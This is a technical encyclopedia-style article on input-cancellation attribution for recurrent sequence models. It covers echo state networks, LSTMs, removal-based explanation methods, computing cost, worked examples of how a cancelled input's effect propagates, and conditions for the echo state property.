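# Input-Cancellation Attribution for Recurrent Sequence Models

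## Recurrent networks and attribution by removal

Input-cancellation attribution measures how much one step of an input sequence contributed to the predictions of a recurrent model, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It sets that step to zero, reruns the model on the whole sequence, and compares the new predictions with the old ones.

A traffic model might receive the number of vehicles that passed a sensor each hour and forecast the number for the next hour. In an invented example, replacing the 08:00 reading with zero and leaving the others unchanged lowers the 09:00 forecast by 300 vehicles, the 10:00 forecast by 80 and the 11:00 forecast by 20, and slightly raises the noon forecast. The later forecasts change even though the model receives the true readings from 09:00 onwards, because it carries a trace of each hour forward and the trace of 08:00 is now different.

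### Hidden state and readout

That trace sits in the hidden state, a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) that the model carries from step to step. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the current input and the previous hidden state. It keeps no other record of earlier inputs, so a reading from twelve hours ago can affect the current forecast only if the hidden state still holds some information about it. A separate part of the model, the readout, turns the hidden state into a prediction.

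Barredo Arrieta, Gil-Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *On the Post-hoc Explainability of Deep Echo State Networks*, formulated input cancellation for echo state networks (ESNs), which are also the easiest recurrent networks to write down. An ESN has random, fixed recurrent weights, and training adjusts only the readout. Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks*, trace the design to a 2001 report by Herbert Jaeger. Wolfgang Maass and co-workers arrived at a similar scheme with spiking neurons a year later. Two equations describe the network:

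x(t+1) = α f(W_in u(t+1) + W x(t)) + (1 − α) x(t)

ŷ(t) = g(W_out [x(t); u(t)])

Here u(t) is the input at step t, a vector of K numbers (K = 1 for a single traffic sensor), and x(t) is the hidden state, a vector of N numbers, one for each neuron in the random network, or "reservoir". The N × K matrix W_in feeds the input into the reservoir, and the N × N matrix W connects the neurons to one another. The activation function f, commonly tanh, maps each neuron's total into a bounded range. The leaking rate α, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, sets how fast the state changes. At α = 0.1, nine tenths of the old state carries over. The newly computed value replaces the old state when α = 1, but it still depends on that state through the term W x(t).

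In the second equation, [x(t); u(t)] joins the hidden state and the current input into one vector. The matrix W_out, with L rows and N + K columns, weights the entries of that vector to produce L outputs. g is another activation function, and the hat on ŷ(t) marks a prediction. The full version in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' paper has one more term, which feeds the output back into the reservoir through another random matrix. That matrix is zero here, so the term vanishes.

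Training an ESN for forecasting uses regularized least squares to find the W_out that minimizes the squared error on the training data plus a penalty on large weights. W_in and W keep their random starting values. This only works if the reservoir has the echo state property, meaning that the influence of its starting state dies away and its state comes to depend only on the inputs. Designers usually aim for this property by scaling down the random weights in W.

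In these equations, cancelling a reading by setting u(T) to zero changes the forecast ŷ(T) both directly, because the readout takes u(T) as an input, and through the hidden state. From T + 1 on, the readout receives true readings again, so any shift that remains comes through the hidden state. Deep ESNs stack several reservoirs, each taking its input from the one below. In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' version, the readout receives only the reservoir states, so even the immediate shift has to pass through a reservoir.

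### Gated networks

In most other recurrent networks, training adjusts the recurrent weights too. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is among the most common of these. Its equations, as Greff, Srivastava and colleagues set them out in *LSTM* (2015), are as follows, leaving out some optional connections and writing the time step as a subscript:

i_t = σ(W_i u_t + R_i h_{t−1} + b_i)

f_t = σ(W_f u_t + R_f h_{t−1} + b_f)

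o_t = σ(W_o u_t + R_o h_{t−1} + b_o)

z_t = tanh(W_z u_t + R_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ z_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The W matrices weight the current input, the R matrices weight the network's previous output h_{t−1}, and the b vectors are constants that training adjusts along with the weights. The function σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element. The first three lines are the gates. The input gate i_t scales how much of the new candidate value z_t enters the memory cell c_t. The forget gate f_t (unrelated to the activation function f above) scales how much of the old cell content stays. The output gate o_t scales how much of the cell passes on to the rest of the network. An LSTM carries two vectors forward, h and c. *A Way out of the Odyssey* (2016) describes h as the "fast" part of the state and c as the "slow" part, since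 c keeps some of its own value from step to step.

The first LSTMs had no forget gate. Greff and colleagues later found, across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, that the forget gate and the output activation function were the LSTM's most critical components.

Gates complicate cancellation because an LSTM recomputes them from every input, whereas an ESN's leaking rate is constant. Zeroing the 08:00 reading changes both what enters the cell at that hour and how much of the previous night's content the cell keeps. The resulting change in the forecast combines these two effects.

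### Explaining a prediction by removing part of the input

Attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. Some attribution methods compute gradients, which describe how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in the input. Removal methods make a large change instead. They remove part of the input, run the model again and compare the two outputs, which requires no access to the model's internals.

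Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 existing methods of this kind and showed that three choices define each one:

- how the method removes a feature (for instance by setting it to zero, or by averaging over many possible values),
- which behavior of the model it examines (a single prediction, say, or the error over a dataset),
- how it condenses the results into a score (by removing features one at a time, for example, or by averaging over many combinations of features).

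Input cancellation removes one step at a time by setting it to zero, then examines the prediction. Covert and colleagues tie all removal-based attribution methods to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that agree in every respect but one. Such pairs are hard to find in the world, but an analyst can make one at will with a trained model, since the weights and all the other inputs stay the same.

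The version that later authors borrowed most directly comes from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their classifier located the object in a picture or relied on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique now known as occlusion. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, occlusion and inspection of the network's features highlighted different parts of the image. The strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to covering the wheel.

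Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, carried the idea over to language, and to recurrent networks among others. They erased words, single dimensions of the vectors that represent words, and hidden units inside the network; erasing a dimension meant setting it to 0. If S is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and S′ is the same quantity after the erasure, their importance score is the average of (S′ − S)/S over the examples. A positive score means that the erasure hurt the model, and a negative one means that it helped. (The printed formula has S and S′ the other way round, but that would cap every score at 1, and the paper reports scores as high as 104.)

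Li and colleagues compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, and a bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence in both directions, on a sentiment task built from film reviews. "Masterpiece" scored 3.3, 32 and 104 respectively. They suggest that the gates make LSTMs better at focusing on words that carry sentiment. That may be right, and the LSTMs were also more accurate, but the score exaggerates the gap. Because it divides by S, it becomes very large when the model starts out nearly certain. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 scores about 103, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.35 scores about 1. A more confident model will therefore produce larger scores even if it uses the word in much the same way.

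The negative scores were useful for finding errors. Erasing "bonehead" from a sentence praising "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" improved the prediction, as did erasing "enjoying" from a complaint that the reviewer should have been enjoying the film. In both cases, the word usually signals the opposite of the sentence's sentiment.

A dimension can have a large score because a model relies heavily on it, even if a retrained model could do without it. Li and colleagues found this with a popular set of 50-dimensional word vectors called GloVe, in which a single dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed that dimension and retrained the models, a second one became dominant. When they removed both and retrained again, performance did not drop.

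Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi proposed the omission score in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). To compute it, they deleted a word from the sentence, which also shortened the sequence by one step. The score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the final hidden states with and without the word, so it is 0 when the two vectors point the same way. The researchers used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler relative of the LSTM in which a gate computed from the input replaces the ESN's constant α. One network predicted an image from its caption, and the other predicted the next word. In the first, nouns had high omission scores and function words had low ones, while the second network's scores were more evenly spread. When they deleted "pizza" from one caption, the best-matching image changed from a pizza on a plate to a table of salad-like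 dishes. The omission score is unsigned and measures change only in the hidden state, so by itself it doesn't show which way a prediction moved.

Suresh, Hunt and colleagues (2017) later applied attribution by removal to time series. In *Clinical Intervention Prediction and Understanding using Deep Networks*, they trained LSTMs on hourly intensive-care records to predict events such as when a patient would go on or come off a ventilator. Citing Zeiler and Fergus, they replaced one variable at a time with random noise and measured how much worse the model became at telling the outcomes apart. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For coming off the ventilator, it fell by as much as 0.30. This method shows which variables the model relies on across many patients, but not which hour mattered for a particular patient.

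Barredo Arrieta and colleagues zeroed the input at one point in the sequence and took the signed difference between the new and old predictions at that point and every later one. They cited Li and colleagues and Kádár and colleagues as earlier work, and observed that research on explaining recurrent networks had concentrated on LSTMs and GRUs. They named their method the "pixel absence effect" because the results can be overlaid on an image as a map. They tried it on image and video classifiers, but not on the traffic forecasts in the same paper. The journal version, *On the post-hoc explainability of deep echo state networks* (2022), appeared in *Neural Computing and Applications*.

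### One removal, many predictions

A feed-forward classifier takes in its whole input at once and keeps no state, so each removal gives one number per output. For example, covering part of a handwritten digit gives ten numbers, one for the change in each digit's probability. A recurrent model that predicts at every step gives a series of numbers per output for each removal. Cancelling an input cannot change earlier predictions, because the network had not yet received that input, unless the network is bidirectional. In a 24-hour traffic record, cancelling the first hour therefore produces 24 shifts, cancelling the second produces 23, and cancelling the last produces one. This makes 300 numbers for a single forecast variable, or n(n + 1)/2 for a sequence of n steps. The text studies used one result per sentence, so they obtained only one score per word.

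An attribution score that keeps only the shift in the model's prediction at the cancelled step can miss inputs whose effects are delayed. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, built a similar score for time-series models, called FIT, which rates each observation by how well it accounts for the change in the model's prediction at the same time step. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, tested FIT on artificial data in which a spike in the input changes the label. FIT scored 0.803 at picking out the decisive observations (1 is perfect) when the label changed at once, but 0.002 when it changed only after a delay.

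Leung and colleagues' own method, WinIT, gives each score two time indices, one for the observation and one for the prediction it affects. It reached 0.996 on the delayed data. Cancellation uses the same two indices, but WinIT removes inputs quite differently, by using a second model to fill in whole stretches of readings. To produce a single figure for each observation, WinIT averages over a window of later predictions, which loses the timing of the effect.

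## How the measurement is made

Cancelling step T does not change the hidden states before T, so only the steps from T onwards need to be rerun. In the procedure below, a prime marks each value that the cancellation changes.

1. Run the model on the original sequence u(1), …, u(n), and store the hidden state x(t) and the prediction ŷ(t) at every step.
2. Restart the model from the stored state x(T − 1), with zeros in place of u(T). This gives the altered state x′(T) and the altered prediction ŷ′(T).
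3. Continue from x′(T) to the end of the sequence, using the recorded inputs u(T + 1), …, u(n).
4. At every step from T to n, subtract the original prediction from the altered one.

The difference is the cancellation effect, as Barredo Arrieta and colleagues defined it:

e(t;T) = ŷ′(t) − ŷ(t), for t ≥ T

The effect is a vector with one entry for each output. If a classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, its effects at each step add up to 0, since the other classes gain whatever probability one class loses. Canceling a different step requires repeating steps 2 to 4 with a new T.

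In an ESN, the input term drops out of the update at the cancelled step:

x′(T) = α f(W x(T − 1)) + (1 − α) x(T − 1)

When an input is cancelled, the reservoir computes that step's state from the previous state alone. In a toy network with a single neuron, each state is the current input plus half the previous state, and the prediction is the state itself. Starting from zero, the inputs 4, 2 and 6 produce the states 4, 4 and 8. Cancelling the second input means replacing it with 0 and recomputing from the first state, 4. The new states are 0 + 2 = 2 and 6 + 1 = 7, so the effects on the second and third predictions are 2 − 4 = −2 and 7 − 8 = −1.

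The stored state has to include everything the model carries forward, such as both h and c for an LSTM or the states of all the reservoirs for a deep ESN. Restarting from a stored state with the true u(T) instead of zeros is a quick check of the code, because every difference should then be zero, apart from rounding error. In a bidirectional network, the rerun has to go in both directions, and there are also effects at t < T.

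Step 3 relies on a record of the later inputs. In free-running prediction, the model uses its own outputs as later inputs, so cancelling an input also changes the inputs that follow it.

### The table of effects

Cancelling each step in turn produces a triangular table. The table below extends the traffic example from the previous section, again with invented numbers. The model forecasts one hour ahead, so it makes the forecast for 09:00 at 08:00, and the first entry in each row has a lag of zero.

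| Cancelled reading | Forecast for 09:00 | Forecast for 10:00 | Forecast for 11:00 | Forecast for noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | −300 | −80 | −20 | +5 |
| 09:00 | – | −260 | −90 | −25 |
| 10:00 | – | – | −210 | −60 |
| 11:00 | – | – | – | −190 |

Each row shows how one reading affects successive forecasts. The 08:00 reading strongly affects the next forecast but has almost no effect by noon. Each column shows how earlier readings affected one forecast, so the last column shows which readings moved the noon forecast. Each diagonal shows effects at a fixed lag. The longest one (−300, −260, −210, −190) shows that the effect of the latest reading shrinks over the morning. The model may respond differently as the morning goes on, or there may just be less traffic to cancel after the rush hour.

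For a classifier that answers only after the last step, the table has only its final column, which holds one effect for each combination of cancelled step and class. If a model produces several outputs at every step, each output has its own table.

Several attribution methods in the *Time Interpret* library (Enguehard, 2023) already use this layout, returning an array of size T × T × N for T time steps and N input features. Enguehard includes the second time dimension because an observation can be important at one prediction time and less important at a later one. The library also includes artificial data from a Hawkes process, for which the correct attributions have two time dimensions. In this process, each event changes the chance of later events by an amount that decays with time, so an event can strongly affect those that follow closely and barely affect distant ones.

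The library adapts the occlusion method to time series by masking only the last input. This gives only the longest diagonal, so the method can miss delayed effects, as FIT did on Leung and colleagues' artificial data.

### Signs and colours

Papers differ in the order of subtraction, so the same finding can appear with opposite signs. If the score is the altered output minus the original output, an input that raised the output has a negative effect, because the output falls without it. With this order, the 08:00 reading has an effect of −300 on the next forecast. Papers on occlusion usually subtract the altered output from the original. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (Arras, Osman and colleagues, 2019) defines the relevance of an input as the original output minus the output with that input set to zero, which would give the same reading a score of +300.

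The order of subtraction isn't always enough to tell what a score's sign means. Li and colleagues also subtract the original value from the altered one, but a word that supports the correct label scores positive in their work because they measure the negative logarithm of the probability, which rises as the probability falls.

Colour schemes also vary between papers. In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' digit maps, blue marks pixels whose cancellation lowers the probability of the class, and red marks pixels whose cancellation raises it. Arras and colleagues use the opposite colours in their sentence heatmaps, with red for words that support the class and blue for words that count against it.

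Other researchers drop the sign. Badger (2022), in *Small Language Models for Tabular Data*, used occlusion on models that receive each row of a table as a string of characters. He took the absolute change in the output or, for a classifier, the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. Leung and colleagues use the same sum in WinIT, after comparing it with two standard measures of the distance between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The choice made little difference on a task of predicting deaths in intensive care. Masking the 5% of observations with the highest scores lowered the area under the ROC curve by 0.078 with the sum of absolute changes, and by 0.076 and 0.075 with the two divergences, with standard deviations of 0.006 to 0.008. It makes sense to store the signed differences, because an analyst can compute unsigned scores from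 them but can't recover the signs from unsigned scores.

### What to cancel

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' formula sets the whole input vector at step T to zero. A single traffic sensor supplies only one number per step, but a hospital model might receive dozens of measurements every hour. Zeroing only one of them shows which measurement mattered as well as when. Arras and colleagues define occlusion both for a single variable and for the entire vector that represents a word.

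The video experiment in the ESN paper requires zeroing some entries of u(T) and keeping the others, because its map distinguishes regions within a frame. Each input vector holds all the pixels of one frame, so the printed formula would blank the entire frame.

One can also cancel several steps together. For the digit images, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cancelled single pixels and then square blobs of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 pixels. The network receives each 28 × 28 image column by column as a sequence of 784 steps, so a 2 × 2 blob consists of two runs of two steps that start 28 steps apart, and an 8 × 8 blob consists of eight runs of eight steps spread over 204 steps. The rerun starts at the first pixel of the blob and uses the true values for the pixels between the runs.

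The effect of cancelling a group of inputs generally differs from the sum of the effects of cancelling each one alone. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) attributes this to the nonlinearity of neural networks, and shows that covering parts of the same image with grey squares of different sizes produces different attribution maps. Cancelling a group can also hide opposite effects. If one reading raises a forecast by 100 vehicles and its neighbour lowers it by 100, cancelling both may leave the forecast unchanged, even though the model uses both.

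Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, found that such offsetting could reverse a comparison between two rankings of the same data. They ranked observations in intensive-care records by importance using integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from zero to the actual input. One ranking kept the sign of the score and put the strongest positive contributions first, while the other used absolute size. When they masked the top 10% of points all at once, 14.5% of the model's predictions changed under the signed ranking and 2.6% under the unsigned one, because masking everything at once favoured points that all pushed in the same direction. When they instead masked the top 50 points one after another and added up the change in the prediction at each step, the unsigned ranking scored higher, at 0.342 against 0.248.

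WinIT scores a single step using two windows. To estimate how much a variable's observation at step a mattered for the prediction at step b, Leung and colleagues first remove the variable from a to b and measure the change in the prediction. Then they remove it from a + 1 to b and subtract the second change from the first. The difference estimates what the observation at a contributed beyond the later readings of the same variable. Plain cancellation leaves those later readings in place, so the two methods can give different results even for the same pair of time indices.

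### What to compare

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores into probabilities. If f_c is the raw score for class c, the standard conversion is

P_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes. Arras and colleagues define occlusion both for the raw score and for the probability, and the two can disagree even about the direction of an effect. Suppose that the correct class has a raw score of 3 and its only rival has 4, so that the correct class has a probability of 0.27. Cancelling a word lowers the scores to 2 and 1. The raw score of the correct class has fallen by 1, but its probability has risen to 0.73, because the rival lost more.

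Arras and colleagues compared the two versions on an LSTM that sorts film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. They deleted up to three words per sentence in order of relevance and recorded how the accuracy changed. In sentences the model had classified correctly, they deleted the most relevant words first. The raw-score version achieved 96% of the drop in accuracy that the probability version did, counting random deletion as zero. In misclassified sentences, they deleted the words with the lowest relevance first, to remove evidence against the correct class. The raw-score version achieved only half the improvement that the probability version did, which they attribute to the raw score ignoring the other classes. For ESN classifiers, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use the probabilities.

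The analyst also chooses whether to record the change in the prediction or the change in its error. If the forecast for 09:00 falls from 1,000 vehicles to 700 when the analyst cancels the 08:00 reading, the prediction changes by −300 regardless of how many vehicles actually passed. The change in error depends on the true count. If 700 vehicles passed, the cancellation removed an error of 300, but if 1,300 passed, it doubled the error from 300 to 600. Suresh and colleagues' noise test and Li and colleagues' erasure score both measure the change in error, so they need the true answers. Jang and colleagues object that measuring error moves the focus of the explanation from the model to the data. If a model has learned a spurious pattern, removing the inputs behind it can improve the model's performance, and a score based on the drop in performance would rate those inputs as harmful or unimportant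 even though the model relies on them. The change in the prediction is the better guide to what a model uses, though the change in error is more useful for finding its faults.

Some forecasting models output a whole curve at once, such as the next 24 hours of traffic. *PAX-TS* (2025) introduces a method for these models that alters part of the input and measures the change in one property of the forecast, such as its trend, its maximum or its value at a chosen point. It also accounts for how far the altered input is from the original. The same idea would work with cancellation, by taking the difference between the property's values before and after part of the input is cancelled.

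### Computing cost

Rerunning the model from step T to the end takes n − T + 1 updates of the hidden state. Cancelling every step in turn therefore takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 updates, whereas rerunning the whole sequence each time would take n². For the digit images, n = 784, so the totals are 307,720 and 614,656 updates. The original run adds another 784 in both cases. The stored states need little memory. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' digit classifier has four reservoirs of 100 neurons, which produce 313,600 numbers per image, or about 2.5 megabytes at 8 bytes each.

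A single pass can also compute the whole table. At each step, a new copy of the network starts from the current state and receives a zero input, while the original and all earlier copies receive the true input. The number of updates stays the same, but the copies don't depend on one another, so a computer can update them in parallel.

Cancelling variables separately multiplies the number of updates by the number of variables. Leung and colleagues' intensive-care data have 28 measurements per hour for 48 hours, so cancelling whole hours would take 1,176 updates per patient, and cancelling each measurement in each hour would take 32,928. Cancelling blobs reduces the computation, since 49 reruns cover a digit image with non-overlapping 4 × 4 squares. Stopping each rerun early also helps. If the effects die out within 50 steps, as they may in a network that forgets quickly, each digit image needs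 about 38,000 updates instead of 307,720.

Arras and colleagues list the computation for occlusion as proportional to the square of the sequence length, whereas gradient methods need only one forward and one backward pass through the sequence. For 784 steps, gradient methods take roughly 200 times less computation. This comparison holds only for a single prediction, because gradients for the whole triangular table would need a separate backward pass from every prediction, and the number of steps would again grow with the square of the length.

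The same computational demands arise when researchers remove parts of a language model's prompt one at a time. Most language models are transformers, which have no single hidden state but can store intermediate results for every position in the text. In models that process text from left to right, these results don't depend on later text, so two prompts with the same beginning can share the results for that beginning. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), reusing them saves about half the computation and gives identical scores apart from rounding. Stored states similarly save about half the updates in a recurrent model.

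Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate the scores instead of computing them exactly. For a prompt of n tokens (words or pieces of words), the exact calculation takes n runs of the model. If the model satisfies a stability condition, their algorithm estimates all n scores to within an error proportional to ε, with a fixed probability of success. The number of runs it needs is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε and does not depend on the length of the prompt. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in their setting, and they tested theirs on a small retrieval task with a language model.

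## How a removed input travels through the hidden state

Subtracting the original run's equations from the altered run's shows how a cancellation's effect on the hidden state changes from step to step. In a linear ESN, where f and g are identity functions, this effect has a short formula.

### Linear networks

Let d(t) = x′(t) − x(t) be the difference between the altered and the original hidden state. Both runs enter step T with the same state x(T − 1), so only the input term differs:

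d(T) = −α W_in u(T)

At every later step the inputs agree and drop out of the subtraction, which leaves

d(t+1) = αW d(t) + (1 − α) d(t) = M d(t), with M = (1 − α)I + αW

where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the difference by M once more. If W_out,x stands for the columns of W_out that weight the hidden state, and W_out,u for those that weight the input, the cancellation effect at lag k is

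e(T+k;T) = −W_out,x M^k α W_in u(T), for k ≥ 1

e(T;T) = −(W_out,x α W_in + W_out,u) u(T)

The second line has an extra term because the readout also receives u(T) directly.

In a single neuron with x(t) = 0.8x(t−1) + u(t), whose state is also the prediction, cancelling an input of 2 gives effects of −2, −1.6, −1.28 and so on, halving about every 3.1 steps. The other inputs don't appear in the formula for these effects, so the effects would be the same in any sequence. With −0.8 in place of 0.8, the effects have the same sizes but alternate in sign (−2, 1.6, −1.28, 1.024), which makes it harder to say whether the input raised the prediction.

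This neuron has no leak (α = 1). With α = 0.1 and the same recurrent weight, M is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98. The first effect is then only −0.2, but it takes about 34 steps to halve. The effects over all lags sum to −10 in both networks, but the leak spreads them over a longer time.

A linear system's impulse response is its output after a single input of 1, when the system starts at rest and receives no other input. For the linear ESN, the impulse response at lag k is H(k) = W_out,x M^k α W_in, plus W_out,u at lag 0, so the cancellation effect is −H(k)u(T). Singh and colleagues plot such a response for a reservoir of 20 neurons, in which one pulse sets off a wave of activity that gradually fades. Cancelling the pulse would leave that network at rest, so the differences in its state would be the same wave with the sign reversed.

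If a linear network starts at rest, each prediction is the sum of H(k)u(t−k) over all lags, so the entries in one column of the table of effects add up to minus the prediction. H(k) is also the gradient of the prediction with respect to the input k steps earlier. Multiplying it by that input gives a popular attribution score, gradient × input, which here equals the cancellation effect with the opposite sign. One backward pass therefore gives the same numbers, apart from sign, as all the reruns for that prediction.

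In a larger reservoir, M can also move the trace of an input from some neurons to others. Suppose each neuron in a ring passes its value to the next one, the input enters at neuron 1, and the readout uses only neuron 6. Cancelling an input then has no effect on the prediction at lags 0 to 4 and its full effect at lag 5. An effect of zero at one lag doesn't mean the hidden state has lost the input. In *Towards a Comprehensive Theory of Reservoir Computing*, Kleyko, Kymn and colleagues (2025) use this predictable movement to recall earlier symbols without training a readout. To find the symbol received d steps ago, they undo d passes through W and compare the result with the code for each symbol.

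### Later inputs change how much survives

With a nonlinear activation function, the effect of an input on later states depends on the inputs that follow it. In the model x(t) = tanh(0.8x(t−1) + u(t)), with x(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the first state is 0.762, and cancelling the first input lowers it to 0. If u(2) = 0, the second state then falls from 0.544 to 0. If u(2) = 3, it falls only from 0.9985 to 0.9951.

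The curve of tanh is steep near zero and almost flat at 3, so when the second input is large, removing the first changes the hidden state very little. The lost effect doesn't return at later steps. If u(3) = 0 in both cases, the shifts at step 3 are −0.409 and −0.0016. Later inputs can also enlarge an effect. With u(2) = −0.3, the shift at step 2 is −0.591 because the two runs lie on either side of zero, where the curve is steepest.

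The general rule for an ESN, at every step after T, is

d(t) = [(1 − α)I + α D(t) W] d(t−1)

D(t) is a diagonal matrix whose entry for each neuron is the average slope of f between the neuron's totals in the original and altered runs. The equation is exact. In the example, the average slope is 0.892 when u(2) = 0 and 0.0057 when u(2) = 3. Multiplying −0.762 by 0.8 and then by each slope gives the two shifts.

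For an infinitesimal change, the average slope becomes the slope at the original total. The matrix in brackets is then the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one, and multiplying the Jacobians of successive steps gives the gradient. Gradient × input therefore doesn't match cancellation when the slopes vary. In the example with u(2) = 0, gradient × input gives 0.237, less than half the size of the cancellation effect, because it uses the slope of tanh at u(1) = 1, which is only 0.42, while cancellation covers the whole change from 1 to 0.

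Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat this dependence on other inputs as a flaw. They view a network as a causal model and define the individual causal effect of setting an input to some value a as the resulting output minus the original output. With a = 0, this is the cancellation effect. They object that interactions with the other inputs can conceal an input's real importance, and they propose averaging over those inputs:

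average causal effect = E[ŷ | do(u_i = a)] − baseline

The "do" means the analyst sets the input to a and lets the other inputs vary as they do in the data. The baseline is this expected output averaged over all values the input can take, or its value at a chosen reference point. Approximating the expected output by f(μ) + ½Tr(HC) avoids running the model on the whole dataset for every value. Here f is the whole network, μ is the vector of average inputs with u_i set to a, H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries.

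Suppose u(2) in the tanh example is 0 half the time and 3 half the time. With zero as the reference point, the average causal effect of u(1) = 1 on the second state is 0.27. This average summarizes the model's behaviour over the data, but it is far from the effect in either sequence. Explaining a particular forecast requires the effect in that sequence, even though other inputs would have changed it.

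Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their method on a GRU with one hidden neuron. The first three values of each sequence were near 1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the rest were near 0. The network reached 98.94% accuracy. In the example they show, their method gave the third value a score of zero, while integrated gradients gave it a positive score. To find out which was right, they took a million sequences and replaced each of the three values separately with noise around zero, which is close to cancelling it. Replacing the first value changed 1,956 predictions, the second changed 9, and the third changed none.

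The network evidently ignored the third value, as the method indicated. But the method also scored the second value above the first, although replacing the first changed about 200 times as many predictions as replacing the second. The test shows that a recurrent network doesn't always depend most on its latest inputs.

### When the trace dies away

The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, which puts a limit on how large the difference between the runs can become. Write ‖W‖ for the norm of W, the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. One step multiplies the length of d by at most c = (1 − α) + α‖W‖, so

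‖d(T+k)‖ ≤ c^k ‖d(T)‖

If ‖W‖ is below 1, so is c, and the cancelled input's effect on the hidden state must shrink toward zero. Singh and colleagues derive this bound for α = 1 and any two input sequences that coincide from some step on, as the original and cancelled sequences do. With c = 0.9, the difference falls below 1% of its original length within 44 steps. An analyst can use the bound to choose in advance where to stop each rerun.

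The same bound holds if the two runs start from different states instead of differing by a cancelled input. A norm below 1 therefore guarantees the echo state property for any inputs. But this condition is strict, and *Edge of stability echo state networks* (2023) explains that designers want more than stability from a recurrent network. They usually follow a looser rule and scale W so that its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is close to 1 or slightly below it.

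In a linear network without a leak, a spectral radius below 1 makes every trace die out eventually, though the trace may grow first. Suppose neuron 1 receives half its own previous value plus four times that of neuron 2, while neuron 2 receives half its own. The spectral radius is 0.5, but the norm is above 4. If an input of 1 enters at neuron 2 and the readout uses neuron 1, cancelling the input changes the readout by 0, −4, −4, −3, −2 and −1.25 over successive steps, and the effect then continues to shrink towards zero.

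With tanh neurons, even a spectral radius of zero doesn't guarantee the echo state property. Consider this network of two neurons:

x₁(t) = tanh(2x₁(t−1) + 2x₂(t−1) + u₁(t))

x₂(t) = tanh(−2x₁(t−1) − 2x₂(t−1) + u₂(t))

Both eigenvalues of W are zero, so without the tanh, the network would lose every trace of the cancelled input within two steps. Suppose the network, with the tanh, receives the constant inputs u₁ = −2 and u₂ = 10. The input of 10 holds x₂ very close to 1, so x₂ contributes about 2 to the first neuron and offsets the −2. This leaves x₁(t) ≈ tanh(2x₁(t−1)), which settles at 0.96 or −0.96, depending on where it started. The influence of the starting state never dies away, so the network lacks the echo state property for this input.

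Cancelling one step in this network can have a permanent effect. If x₁ is at 0.96 and the analyst zeroes both inputs for a single step, x₁ falls to −0.96 on the next step and stays there even after the original inputs return. The cancellation effect on x₁ therefore remains at about −1.9.

The spectral-radius rule comes from approximating the reservoir by a linear system around the zero state with zero input. *Chasing the Echo State Property* (2018) notes that for other inputs the rule is neither sufficient nor necessary. The neuron x(t) = tanh(2x(t−1) + u(t)) shows why it isn't necessary. Its spectral radius is 2, and with zero input it can settle at either of two values. With a constant input of 3, the argument of the tanh is at least 1 whenever the previous state is between −1 and 1. The slope of the tanh is then at most 0.42, so each step multiplies the difference between two states by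 at most 0.84.

*Edge of stability echo state networks* treats the echo state property as belonging to the reservoir and its input together. *A local Echo State Property through the largest Lyapunov exponent* (2014) also uses a definition specific to a particular input, and notes that a network can have the property while temporarily enlarging differences. In such a network, the effect of cancelling an input may grow for several steps before it fades.

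The literature still often presents the rule as a guarantee. Singh and colleagues state as a theorem that a spectral radius below 1 is sufficient for tanh networks, but the two-neuron network is a counterexample. Their proof chooses a measure of distance that W always shrinks, then assumes that tanh never increases it. That assumption can fail because tanh compresses each neuron separately, while the chosen measure combines them. Kleyko and colleagues give the same rule, and it holds for their reservoirs because they use permutation and orthogonal matrices multiplied by a factor below 1. Permutation and orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so the norm of the scaled matrix equals its spectral radius.

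Many reservoirs fall between the two conditions, with a spectral radius below 1 and a norm above 1. Basterrech (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, examined the accuracy and states of such reservoirs and found that the border of the echo state property seemed to lie closer to the norm condition than to the spectral-radius one. This is a reason to test a trained network directly, by running it on real data from several starting states and checking that the states converge.

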